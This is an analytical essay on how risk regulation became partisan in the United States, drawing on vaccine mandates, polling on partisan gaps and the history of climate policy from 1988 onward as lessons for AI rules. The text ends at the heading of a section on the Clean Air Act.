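# Keeping risk regulation bipartisan: what nuclear power, biosecurity and climate policy show for AI

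## How a risk becomes a party issue, and how to tell

Risk regulation means the laws, agencies and standards that limit the harm a technology can do. Governments apply it to greenhouse gas emissions, nuclear reactors and laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, including gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily). In the 2020s, some began applying it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Promoting or funding a technology is a separate matter and can divide politicians differently. For example, a senator may vote for reactor subsidies and against the agency that inspects reactors.

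In the United States, some risk rules have kept the support of both major parties, while others are now backed by only one. A rule that only one party wants is open to policy reversal, in which the other party undoes it after taking power. Foreign governments also have less reason to match a commitment that may last only four years. People who want AI rules to last have drawn advice from several decades of both kinds of cases in climate policy, nuclear power and biosecurity. To judge that advice, we need a way to measure partisanship and some idea of how it arises.

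### Opinion, votes and survival

Cross-party support means backing from substantial numbers of people in each major party. It can show in public opinion, legislative votes, or a rule's survival after a change of government, and a rule can do well on one of these measures but badly on another.

Public opinion is the easiest sign to track, but it constrains politicians the least. Voters may agree about a risk that few of them ever think about, and a politician then loses little by ignoring them. Low salience, meaning little attention from voters and politicians, can also help a rule, because legislators of both parties may pass a technical bill before anyone has told their supporters to object. Votes in Congress are stronger evidence than polls, but Congress often packs small measures into large budget or defense bills, and a vote for the whole bill is weak evidence of support for any one part.

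The hardest test is whether a rule survives a hostile government. It is also the slowest, because nobody can apply it until power has changed hands. A hostile government can repeal a rule, but it can also rewrite it, replace the members of a committee, cut an agency's budget or stop enforcing the rule. Federal law can also preempt, or override, state rules on the same subject. Survival doesn't always mean that both parties support a rule. Some rules last only because the Senate is deadlocked or companies have already paid to comply.

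### Calculating a partisan gap

The standard measure for opinion is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of each party's supporters who hold a view. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults (400 Democrats, 400 Republicans and 200 independents) two questions about a new industrial solvent.

| Invented question | Democrats answering yes | Republicans answering yes | Partisan gap | All adults answering yes |
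|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should companies have to test the solvent for safety before selling it? | 340 of 400 (85%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 10 points | 80% |
| Should a new federal agency have the power to ban the solvent? | 300 of 400 (75%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 40 points | 54% |

The same people answered both questions on the same day, so nobody became more partisan in between. The second question adds a federal agency and a ban, and many Republicans who want testing dislike one or the other. From these answers, an advocate could truthfully report that large majorities of both parties want safeguards, and an opponent that solvents divide the country.

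With 400 people in each party, sampling error on the 10-point gap is five or six points either way, so a rise from 10 to 13 between two polls is little evidence of a real change. The gap also doesn't show the level of support. If 95 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans agree, the gap is 20 points, the same as if 55 and 35 percent do, but most Republicans agree only in the first case.

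Recent polls on childhood vaccines show the wording effect. In a poll by Echelon Insights and Impact Research, which Business Wire carried in February 2026, 97 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans called vaccines essential for public health, a gap of 15 points. Rodriguez (2025) reported that in a Harvard and de Beaumont Foundation survey, 90 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans said schools should require vaccination, a gap of 22 points. When Senate Republicans' pollsters asked in September 2025 about Florida's decision to end all vaccine mandates, 50 percent of Republicans and 17 percent of Democrats supported it, a gap of 33 points, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Yet 60 percent of Republicans in the same poll agreed that the benefits of childhood vaccines far outweigh the risks. The pollsters and dates differ, so wording does not explain all of the spread,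 but we would expect this pattern if the parties disagree more about compulsion than about vaccines. That October, the health research organization KFF (2026) still found that supporters of both parties had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines.

### How views come to follow party lines

Most people have no opinion about a new or technical risk until someone they trust gives them one. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or commentator about which side of an issue their supporters belong on. Voters who hear that their party backs a measure take this as a sign that it fits their values, and then interpret its details accordingly.

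In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested how far party endorsement affects people's views of a policy. In the first of four studies, 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, all with strong views on welfare, read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. Half read about a generous plan that gave a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The others read about a harsh plan that gave $250 a month, with no food stamps and a lifetime limit of a year and a half. Cohen also varied the level of party support given in the report, which was either 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans or the reverse.

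On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor), liberals gave the plan an average of 5.46 if they thought Democrats supported it and 3.15 if they thought Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with their party's support and 2.69 without. Whether the plan was generous or harsh did not significantly affect how liberals and conservatives divided over it. In a second study, liberals who saw no mention of a party rated the generous plan 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31, so the first result was not simply due to students failing to read the plan. When endorsements were added, liberals preferred a harsh plan from Democrats (5.00) to a generous one from Republicans (3.20). Endorsements swayed students who rated themselves knowledgeable about welfare as much as the rest. Participants in the first study said that the plan's details (5.71 out of 7) and their own philosophy of government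 (5.88) had shaped their views much more than party had (3.25).

Cohen's participants were small groups of committed partisans, judging an invented policy on which the parties were almost unanimous. Real party cues are usually more mixed. Cohen also expected cues to have less effect on issues whose moral meaning is already settled, such as abortion, which suggests that they should matter most for an unfamiliar technology. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people relied less on party when they had clear information about a policy, but that urging them to think harder had no measurable effect.

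Repeated cues produce sorting, in which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. Sorting can happen without any change in the country's overall opinion. If two parties are the same size, and support for a rule goes from 50 percent in each to 80 percent in one and 20 percent in the other, total support stays at 50 percent while the gap between the parties grows from zero to 60 points. A study of Brazilian voters, *‘Them’ without ‘us’*, draws a similar distinction between how far apart two camps stand and how consistently their disagreements follow party lines. Some people sort by changing their view and others by changing their party, and two polls of different people cannot show who did which.

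Politicians' incentives also tend to make a risk partisan, even if nobody intends it. This happens through issue ownership, the public's habit of associating an issue with one party. A party that campaigns on a risk for years earns a reputation for caring about it. Its candidates then gain whenever the risk is in the news, so they raise it more. Their opponents do better by changing the subject or attacking the proposed remedy, and soon the opponents' supporters hear about the risk mainly from critics.

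Attacks on a proposed remedy can lead people to doubt the risk itself. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) gave that name to doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. In one of their experiments, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, along with a proposed response. When the response was a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, such as through new green technology, 55 percent did. Democrats' answers did not differ between the two versions, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), which also reports the figures for Republicans.

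Democrats had no reason to dislike either remedy, so their steady views do not show that they are immune to the effect. In another of the experiments, people with liberal views on guns played down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. The samples had only 120 to 188 people each, so probably only a few dozen Republicans read each version of the climate text. A later paper from the same group, *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025), strengthens the case with four experiments on issues that did not initially divide the parties. Pairing these issues with a liberal or conservative solution was enough to split people over how serious the problem was. Part of the split came from people exaggerating a problem when they liked the remedy.

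People also judge a risk by what their own group believes, whether or not politicians are involved. The legal scholar Dan Kahan calls this cultural cognition. For most people, being wrong about a distant risk has no personal consequences, while disagreeing with friends, family or church can have serious ones. Once a position on the risk marks someone as a member of the group, people use their reasoning to defend it. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, argue that those who understand science best are then likely to be the most divided. The groups are defined by values, such as attachment to traditional gender roles or to equality, and they overlap with the parties but do not match them exactly.

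### Hepatitis B and HPV: two vaccines compared

Kahan's best-known example compares vaccines against two similar viruses. Hepatitis B can spread through sex and can cause liver cancer. The human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and is the main cause of cervical cancer. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended universal vaccination against hepatitis B in 1991 and against HPV, for girls aged 11 and 12, in 2006. States added hepatitis B to their lists of shots required for school with almost no dispute. Dozens of state legislatures considered bills to do the same for HPV, and all but one rejected them. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) reports that 33 percent of adolescent girls and 7 percent of boys had completed the HPV series by 2013. Hepatitis B coverage stayed around or above 90 percent throughout the HPV dispute.

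The obvious explanation is that a shot against a sexually transmitted infection for schoolgirls offends religious conservatives. Kahan's group, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* page argues, accepts this but thinks it incomplete, because hepatitis B raised the same issue and passed quietly. Kahan and Landrum put the difference down to choices made by Merck, which manufactured the HPV vaccine Gardasil:

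- Merck asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for fast-track approval, which is open only to treatments for serious disease. Cervical cancer qualified, so the initial approval covered females only, and newspapers were soon writing about a "promiscuity" vaccine. On the ordinary schedule, Kahan and Landrum estimate, the FDA would have approved the shot for both sexes within three years.
- The company then paid for a campaign to get mandates through state legislatures. The usual route runs through public health boards, which update the school list under powers that legislatures have delegated to them and which attract little press. Merck's lobbying partner, Women in Government, was known for promoting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion.
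- Merck also agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered a mandate. Reporters uncovered the money, the Texas legislature overturned the order, and Merck ended its campaign.

On this account, parents who would have heard about the vaccine from their pediatrician heard about it from political news instead. A 2010 experiment by Kahan and colleagues supports that step. The researchers showed people arguments about the HPV vaccine from fictional public health experts whose apparent values were close to or far from the reader's own. When each expert took the side readers would expect from someone with those values, readers' views moved further apart. When the experts switched sides, the division disappeared.

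The rest of the account is harder to establish, because the two vaccines differed in more than their makers' tactics. Some policymakers and pediatricians interviewed in the research that *Barriers and facilitators to HPV vaccination of young women in high-income countries* reviews saw no case for a school mandate, since HPV does not spread in classrooms. Hepatitis B is only a partial counterexample, because it also spreads through blood and is especially dangerous to infants. *How Did We Get Here* lists other objections to compulsory HPV vaccination, including libertarian opposition to state power and mistrust of drug companies. In a 2007 poll it cites, about 70 percent of Americans agreed that drug companies put profits ahead of people. That mistrust could have hurt any new vaccine, though Merck's conduct gave people plenty of reason for it.

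Age and timing matter too. The 1991 hepatitis B recommendation covered infants, so a parent could accept the shot without thinking about a daughter's future sex life. Kahan and Landrum date that vaccine's approval to the late 1990s, but it was approved in 1981. This weakens their comparison somewhat, because doctors had a decade of experience with hepatitis B vaccination before the universal recommendation, whereas legislatures were debating mandates within about a year of the HPV vaccine's approval.

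What happened next with HPV gives Kahan's explanation modest support. Rhode Island added the vaccine to its school requirements in 2015 through its health department, the quiet route that he recommends. But Virginia had got there by legislation, after Merck agreed to open a Gardasil plant in the state, and with an opt-out so broad that *The feminization of HPV* calls enforcement impossible. Two decades after approval, according to *A comprehensive review of HPV vaccination policies in the United States*, only Virginia, Rhode Island, Hawaii and the District of Columbia require the vaccine for school. If the wrong route were the whole trouble, more states should have taken the right one by now. (Kahan could reply that a party label, once attached, is slow to come off.)

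Hepatitis B vaccination, meanwhile, is no longer a quiet issue. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., health secretary in the second Trump administration, replaced the members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. In December 2025 the new members voted 8–3 to stop recommending the birth dose for babies whose mothers test negative (KFF, *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine*, 2025). A federal judge blocked the change in March 2026, and litigation continues. Even so, about a third of newborns did not get the shot at birth in the first half of 2026 (Levin-Scherz, *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*, 2026).

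By then, public opinion also had a party gap. In a survey of 1,637 adults just before the vote, 90 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans, including independents who lean toward each party, said they would be likely to recommend the vaccine for a newborn in their household, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn, Partisan Differences* (2025). Leaving the recommendation to a committee had kept it out of politics for over thirty years, but also allowed one official to reopen it by changing the committee's members, without a vote in Congress.

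### Limits of learning from cases

The vaccine comparison is unusually neat, but at least five things could explain the difference in outcome: the approval route, the lobbying, the girls-only label, the age of the patients and the length of experience. Two cases are too few to show which of these mattered. Adding climate, reactors and pathogens brings in more cases but also more differences, since a power station has little in common with a childhood shot. An experiment such as Cohen's can isolate one mechanism, but it tests that mechanism only on students, for an hour.

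Hindsight is also a problem, because researchers study the HPV vaccine knowing it became a political fight and then look back for the decisions that caused it. Other companies may have lobbied legislatures just as clumsily without starting a fight, and those cases would count against the theory if anyone collected them. Kahan and Landrum have a fair answer for their own case. Public health experts warned about the mandate campaign while it was under way, and the first experiments date from the same period. Few of the lessons people draw from climate or nuclear policy have evidence recorded that early.

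Hostility between the parties' supporters has also grown, and it affects issues that have no history of conflict. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, a study of responses to Covid-19, found that dislike of the other party made little difference on subjects that were already political but politicized ones that had seemed neutral. A rule from the 1970s or 1990s may therefore have won both parties' votes for reasons that had little to do with its framing. Hepatitis B is a difficult example because the virus and the birth dose were much the same in 2025 as in 1991.

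## How climate policy became partisan in the United States

Climate change is the standard American example of a risk that became one party's cause. In March 2026, Gallup found that 82 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. More than a third of Republicans thought the effects would never happen. Yet politicians of both parties took up the issue in the late 1980s, and a Republican president signed the first climate treaty.

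Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, traces how environmentalism became partisan in *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, part of a longer 2024 study. Heninger focuses on the people and organizations involved, and puts much of the responsibility on environmentalists' choice of allies. Others blame the fossil fuel industry, Democrats' dominance of news about climate change, or an unavoidable conflict of interests.

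### Interest in both parties, 1988 to 1992

As an undergraduate, Al Gore took classes from Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to study global warming. When the Reagan administration cut federal climate research in the early 1980s, Gore, by then a Democratic congressman from Tennessee, led hearings against the cuts and got some of them reversed. The administration was still willing to act on climate. The historian Spencer Weart, whom Heninger cites, calls the administration the principal architect of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that has summarized climate science since 1988.

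Global warming became a public issue in the summer of 1988, when drought left the Mississippi too low for much of its barge traffic and large fires burned in Yellowstone. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told a Senate hearing that he was "99 percent" certain the greenhouse effect had arrived. Many climate scientists thought the evidence was not yet that strong, and a few publicly rebuked him. In August, George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to answer the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect."

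Environmental groups now made warming a main cause, partly because it united separate campaigns. People who wanted to save tropical forests, conserve energy or clean up the air could all present their goals as ways to cut carbon dioxide. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, argued that acting on warming would produce good energy policy even if the theory were wrong. Conservatives who disliked that energy policy could easily conclude that its supporters had wanted it all along and were using warming to justify it.

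In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. The Senate approved it that October by a division vote, in which senators stand and the presiding officer counts them without recording names. Treaties need a two-thirds majority, so many senators from each party must have supported it. But the convention set no binding limits on emissions, at the Bush administration's insistence. The vote is good evidence that Republicans accepted climate change as a legitimate concern, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted a costly remedy.

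### The 1993 energy tax

In the 1992 campaign, Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate and won the endorsement of the Sierra Club and other environmental groups. His administration soon proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs), a unit of heat. The BTU tax applied to energy content rather than emissions, though people sometimes remember it as a carbon tax. It exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but not nuclear power or hydroelectricity, which also emit very little carbon. To win votes, the administration exempted particular industries. More industries then asked for exemptions, and the tax lost much of its purpose without becoming more popular.

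The House passed the tax in May 1993 as part of a budget bill, by 219 votes to 213. No Republican voted for it, and 38 Democrats voted against it. The Senate then replaced it with a small increase in the gasoline tax, so House Democrats had cast an unpopular vote for a tax that never became law. In November 1994 Republicans won control of the House for the first time in 40 years.

Heninger counts the energy tax among the causes of that defeat, but how much it contributed is hard to estimate. The same budget raised income taxes on high earners. The National Rifle Association was campaigning against Democrats over a ban on assault weapons, and Newt Gingrich, who led the Republican campaign, had turned the local races into a national one. The party-line vote of 1993 is also limited evidence of members' views on climate, since they were voting on Clinton's whole budget.

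### The Kyoto Protocol

The 1992 convention had called for a later agreement with binding limits, and governments planned to settle it at Kyoto in December 1997. That July the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any treaty that limited emissions in developed countries without also committing developing countries to limits in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

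This is sometimes called the last major cross-party action on climate, but senators could support it for opposite reasons. Some wanted no treaty at all, while others, such as the Democrat John Kerry, wanted one that included China and India.

The Kyoto talks nearly collapsed, and Gore, now vice president, flew there to help save them. The resulting protocol limited emissions only for developed countries. The administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, where it needed two-thirds of the votes. Shortly before the talks, the Senate had voted unanimously against joining such an agreement. Heninger is unsure whether the Senate had left the negotiators too little room or the administration had ignored its advice.

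The fight over Kyoto is a rare case in which researchers surveyed the public before and after a climate debate. During the debate, the Clinton administration ran a media campaign for the treaty while conservative think tanks published more and more material against it. Public awareness of the issue rose, but the overall shares of people who believed in warming and wanted action barely changed. Within a few months, however, partisan sorting had begun, as strong Democrats moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it.

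### Cap and trade, 2003 to 2010

In the 2000s, supporters of climate legislation turned to cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit, and lets companies trade them so that the cuts happen where they cost least. Economists and many Republicans had favored the method because it leaves decisions to the market. John McCain, a Republican senator from Arizona, sponsored a national bill with the Democrat Joseph Lieberman. The Senate rejected it 43–55 in October 2003 and rejected a second version, which added support for nuclear power, 38–60 in 2005.

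In 2008 both presidential candidates, McCain and Barack Obama, ran on cap and trade. The following June the House passed a bill by the Democrats Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, with eight Republicans in favor. Republican opponents called it "cap and tax." Lindsey Graham, the one Republican senator who had been working on a companion bill, withdrew in April 2010, and Democratic leaders gave up in July without a Senate vote. That summer Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost a primary by a wide margin. (Inglis had also angered conservatives on other issues, including the 2008 bank rescue.)

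| Vote | Result | Republicans, for and against | Democrats, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention, Senate, 1992 | Approved | No names recorded | No names recorded |
| Budget with energy tax, House, May 1993 | Passed 219–213 | 0–175 | 218–38 |
| Byrd-Hagel resolution, Senate, 1997 | Passed 95–0 | None against | None against |
| McCain-Lieberman bill, Senate, 2003 | Failed 43–55 | 6–45 | 36–10 |
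| Waxman-Markey bill, House, 2009 | Passed 219–212 | 8–168 | 211–44 |

Whenever Congress voted on a measure that would have raised fossil fuel prices, at least 88 percent of the Republicans voting opposed it, even when a Republican had written the bill. Between 15 and 22 percent of Democrats also opposed these measures, and many of them came from states or districts that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry. One independent voted in favor in 1993 and in 2003. Only two votes drew clear support from both parties, one to approve a treaty without binding limits and one to oppose a treaty that had them.

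### When the public divided

The longest record of public opinion comes from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since the 1970s whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on the environment. The sociologists Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap analyzed the answers from 1974 to 2012. By AI Impacts' reading of their data in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, Democrats in the mid-to-late 1970s were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say "too little." Support for more spending rose in both parties during the 1980s, but faster among Republicans, and the gap closed by the end of the decade. After 1990, Democratic support stayed about the same while Republican support fell sharply.

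The Society Pages, a sociology site, instead summarizes the same study as showing a gap that held steady from 1974 to 1990 and then grew. Each year's survey had only about 1,500 respondents, so a 10-point gap is hard to distinguish from a five-point one. If the gap did close in the 1980s, environmentalism briefly stopped being a party issue. In both accounts, the gap grew after 1990.

Members of Congress divided at about the same time. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores each member's votes. Mother Jones' *When Did Republicans Start Hating the Environment* compared the parties' average scores from 1970 to 2013 and found the clearest break in the early 1990s. Congressional Republicans had been somewhat less favorable to environmental laws for decades before then.

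Part of the swing may have had little to do with the environment. Washington State University's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House* describes research by the sociologist Erik Johnson, who found that Republican voters turn against environmental spending when a Democrat becomes president, because they expect overreach, and support it again when a Republican does. *Environmental Policy Attitudes*, by Konisky, Milyo and Richardson, likewise suggests that support peaked in the late 1980s in reaction to Reagan's cutbacks. This would explain why Republicans appeared much more supportive of environmental protection under Reagan and Bush than under Clinton. It also means that using the late 1980s as a baseline makes the issue look more bipartisan than it was, because the measured gap was likely to widen once a Democrat took office.

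But the pattern can't account for opinion on warming in the 2000s, when the gap between the parties kept growing under George W. Bush. It should have narrowed if Republicans relaxed whenever their own party held the White House. Gallup has asked about warming regularly since 1997, and AI Impacts finds that the gap grew from about 15 points that year to more than 50 in 2021. By 2001, Gallup reports, Democrats were already more worried than Republicans on every measure. Democrats later became almost unanimous in their concern, while Republicans grew less concerned. Between about 2015 and 2021 the parties moved further apart even though national opinion was steady.

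Global warming also divided people more than other environmental subjects did. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber 2013) compares Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. According to AI Impacts' account of the results, the partisan gap in concern about the environment in general was about as wide as the gap on illegal immigration and wider than the gap on any other political issue polled. The gap on global warming was about twice that. People can see pollution in a local river for themselves, but most depend on others for their view of the global climate.

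### Comparison with other countries

Pew Research Center surveyed 17 advanced economies in early 2021, and the American divide was the widest on most questions. The survey compared people on the political left and right, which overlaps with party but isn't the same thing. Pew Research Center's *In Response to Climate Change, Citizens in Advanced Economies Are Willing To* (2021) and a shorter companion piece, Pew Research Center's *Americans are less concerned* (2021), give these figures:

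| Question | US left | US right | US difference | Widest difference elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to change how they live and work | 94% | 45% | 49 points | Canada, 26 |
| Concerned that climate change will harm them | 87% | 28% | 59 points | Australia, 41 |
| Own country is handling climate change well | 26% | 67% | 41 points | Australia, 50 |

AI Impacts' often-repeated finding that the American gap is almost twice as wide as any other comes from the first question. It is correct for that question, but the American lead is smaller on personal harm, and Australia has a wider gap than the United States on how well the government is doing. AI Impacts also counts seven places with no significant gap, but three of them have no figure at all because Pew measured ideology in only 14 of the 17 places. In all 14, people on the left were more concerned about personal harm than people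 on the right. Climate policy therefore leans left almost everywhere, but it divided people more consistently in the United States than anywhere else in the survey.

France and South Korea also have bitter party conflict, but their parties do not divide much over climate. Heninger takes this as a sign that the American outcome was avoidable. AI Impacts found no correlation across 14 countries between perceived party conflict and the gap between left and right on climate. A French reader of Heninger's history objected that perceived conflict is the wrong measure. The reader argued that France lacks the kind of party that would fight climate policy, since its mainstream right stands roughly where Joe Biden does and no large French party opposes gun control or abortion. Heninger replied that even the French far right accepts climate agreements. This shows that a nationalist party can accept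 climate policy, but not that a party as hostile to regulation as the Republicans could.

### Fossil fuel interests

The simplest explanation for the split is that climate policy threatened the income of some of the country's largest companies. Those companies had little reason to fight while politicians only held hearings and signed a treaty without binding emissions limits. Once Democrats proposed an energy tax and then binding cuts, the companies needed defenders in Congress, and Republicans, who already favored business and low taxes, were the natural choice. On this view, the split would have happened even if environmentalists had treated Republicans better.

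The timing fits this explanation, and so, roughly, does the Pew survey: Canada and Australia, two of the countries with the widest divides after the United States, are also large exporters of fossil fuels. But Britain has an oil industry too, and its left and right did not differ significantly over changing how they live. Economic interest more easily explains why somebody opposed climate policy than why one party did. According to Heninger, fossil fuel companies had no strong tendency to favor Republicans before the 1990s, although oil production was concentrated in Republican-leaning states. Coal also had powerful Democratic supporters, including Byrd.

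By 2009 business was no longer united on climate policy. General Electric, Duke Energy and several other large companies had joined environmental groups in calling for cap and trade. If company interests had directly determined the parties' positions, some Republicans should have followed these firms toward a compromise, but the party moved further away from one.

### Organized doubt

Industry may have had a more lasting effect by changing what conservatives believed about the science. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions. Conservative think tanks took industry money and hired or promoted scientists who doubted the mainstream view. They most often argued that the evidence for warming was uncertain and that action would damage the economy.

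McCright and his co-authors consider this mobilization the main reason the gap opened after 1990. Heninger's chronology partly supports them. The Marshall Institute published the first skeptical work by a major conservative think tank in 1991, before Clinton took office. After Republicans took over Congress, committees held fewer hearings on climate and invited skeptics and mainstream scientists in similar numbers. Newspapers also began treating the science as a dispute between two sides. People who follow political news closely should pick up such messages first, and this seems to have happened. In the 1990s, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about warming, but later the conservatives who followed the news became the most skeptical. Conservatives' doubts about evolution, an older dispute with less news coverage, were not linked to how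 closely they followed the news.

The dates also fit this account poorly. Until 1996 most think tanks published nothing on warming, and their output grew in 1996 and 1997, after the Republicans had won Congress and just as Kyoto approached. Heninger can't tell whether the think tanks led the politicians or followed them. The Global Climate Coalition disbanded in 2001, and the mainstream press stopped giving skeptics equal space in 2003 and 2004, yet the partisan gap in public opinion kept growing. Skeptics had other outlets by then, such as talk radio and Fox News, so the campaign had not ended. But by the mid-2000s, knowing who was demanding action was enough to make a Republican voter doubt the science, even without hearing from a skeptical expert.

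More education did not narrow the partisan divide over climate change. Using Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, McCright and Dunlap (2011) found that more educated Democrats were more concerned about warming, while among Republicans the relationship was weak or even negative. This resembles Kahan's findings on cultural cognition. It also suggests that Republicans' doubts did not come from ignorance of the science, since educated Republicans would then have had fewer of them.

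### Cues from the other party

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula 2020) puts more weight on Democrats. People take cues from politicians they dislike as well as from their own side, and if a disliked politician keeps demanding action on warming, they may decide the cause is not for people like them. To test this, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They then used software to count messages in news stories from each party and from other possible influences, and checked which counts moved together with skepticism.

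Messages from politicians, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in climate skepticism, including among Republican voters. Politicians tend to speak up when opinion is already shifting, so this association alone couldn't show that their messages contributed to the changes. An experiment that gave different party cues to 3,000 Americans recruited online provided further evidence that they did.

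Al Gore, a Democrat, was the best-known advocate of climate policy for two decades, as a congressman, vice president, presidential candidate and filmmaker. His 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* barely changed overall opinion, but more Democrats became activists and more Republicans became skeptics. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* says climate change went from a "hard" issue, which seems to require technical expertise, to an "easy" one, which people react to immediately out of habit and loyalty.

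Still, Merkley and Stecula's evidence does not separate the effect of who was speaking from the effect of what they proposed very well. Democrats appeared in the news mostly when they were proposing taxes, treaties and caps, so Republicans who recoiled may have been reacting to the proposals. Campbell and Kay's experiments on solution aversion show that disliking a remedy can make people doubt warming even when no politician is involved. Pew's 2021 survey found that 63 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats thought international climate action would mostly harm the American economy, so people were plainly thinking about the remedy. The online experiment cannot settle the matter either, because it took place after climate had been partisan for many years, when participants already knew what each party was supposed to say.

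The finding also poses a problem for Democratic politicians who want a climate law. They can't pass one without arguing for it, but doing so seems to harden the opposition.

### Did environmentalists choose the wrong allies?

Heninger's explanation starts with the environmental movement. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and environmentalists sought alliances with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans, who were still receptive. These mistakes, and several badly designed proposals that followed, gave fossil fuel companies the chance to win over Republicans. Most conservative think tanks had no public position on climate until the mid-1990s, and Heninger thinks environmentalists might have persuaded some of them.

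One critic, who reviewed the study as if for an academic conference, would have rejected it. The study finds each of several other explanations insufficient and concludes that the remaining one is right. That is a weak way to explain a large political change, because several insufficient causes may have been enough together, and the author may not have thought of the real one. The critic also found very little about what environmental groups did in those years. Gore and Clinton, who were politicians with their own goals, made most of the decisions the study describes. The critic found no support for the central charge that the movement worked exclusively with one party.

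A former environmental lobbyist recalls the outreach that Heninger says was missing, though this is one person's memory. The lobbyist, who worked in Washington from about 1990 to 2001, describes building coalitions with members of both parties and working closely with the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and other conservative groups. By 2001 those coalitions were breaking down, as partners on each side began to fear losing funding and access. The lobbyist blames pressure for party discipline, including the K Street Project, a Republican effort to make lobbying firms hire party loyalists.

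The timing also counts against the idea that environmental groups drove Republicans away by siding with Democrats. The Sierra Club endorsed Walter Mondale over Reagan in 1984, yet Republican voters' support for environmental spending kept rising for several years afterward. The critic makes a similar point about Gore, whose fight against Reagan's research cuts caused no visible split at the time.

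Heninger thinks environmentalists could have found a prominent or rising Republican to play the role Gore played for Democrats. The critic doubts that a movement can produce such a person at will, since Gore's interest came from a college class, long before any environmental group sought a champion. The critic also thinks that without Gore, the most likely result may have been that both parties ignored climate change. Gore came within a few hundred Florida votes of the presidency in 2000, so backing him may have been a reasonable risk even though he lost.

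In replies to readers, Heninger has conceded part of this, agreeing that comparisons with other countries and earlier decades help in thinking about what would have happened but don't establish it. Heninger also accepts that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks made choices, and considers those choices more blameworthy than the environmentalists'. The study concentrates on environmentalists because Heninger wrote it for activists, who can change their own behavior but not an oil company's. This is a sensible reason to study the movement, but it isn't evidence that the movement's choices mattered most.

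Heninger's case is best supported on timing. Republican leaders in 1988 treated warming as a real problem, and conservative institutions took years to settle on opposition, so small-government conservatism did not automatically lead to denial of the science. The criticism of the Clinton administration also holds up fairly well. The administration's energy tax penalized two low-carbon sources of power, and at Kyoto it accepted terms that 95 senators had just rejected. Merkley and Stecula's findings give independent reason to think that Democrats' prominence on the issue did harm, whoever was responsible for that prominence.

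It is much less clear that better conduct by environmentalists would have kept Republican support once a serious bill arrived. The McCain-Lieberman bill is the closest test, since it used a market method and had a famous Republican sponsor, and it won six of the 51 Republican votes in the Senate. Heninger could answer that climate policy was already partisan by 2003. Congress never voted on a comparable bill in 1990 or 1991, when a Republican president was still promising to act.

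## What partisanship did to American climate regulation

Congress has never passed a national limit on carbon dioxide emissions. After a cap-and-trade bill failed in 2010, Democratic presidents wrote rules under the 1970 Clean Air Act and joined the 2015 Paris Agreement without seeking Senate approval. Donald Trump then used the same presidential powers to undo most of this. As of late 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement and due to leave the 1992 climate convention. It has no federal greenhouse gas standards for cars and few for power plants.

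### Rules under the Clean Air Act

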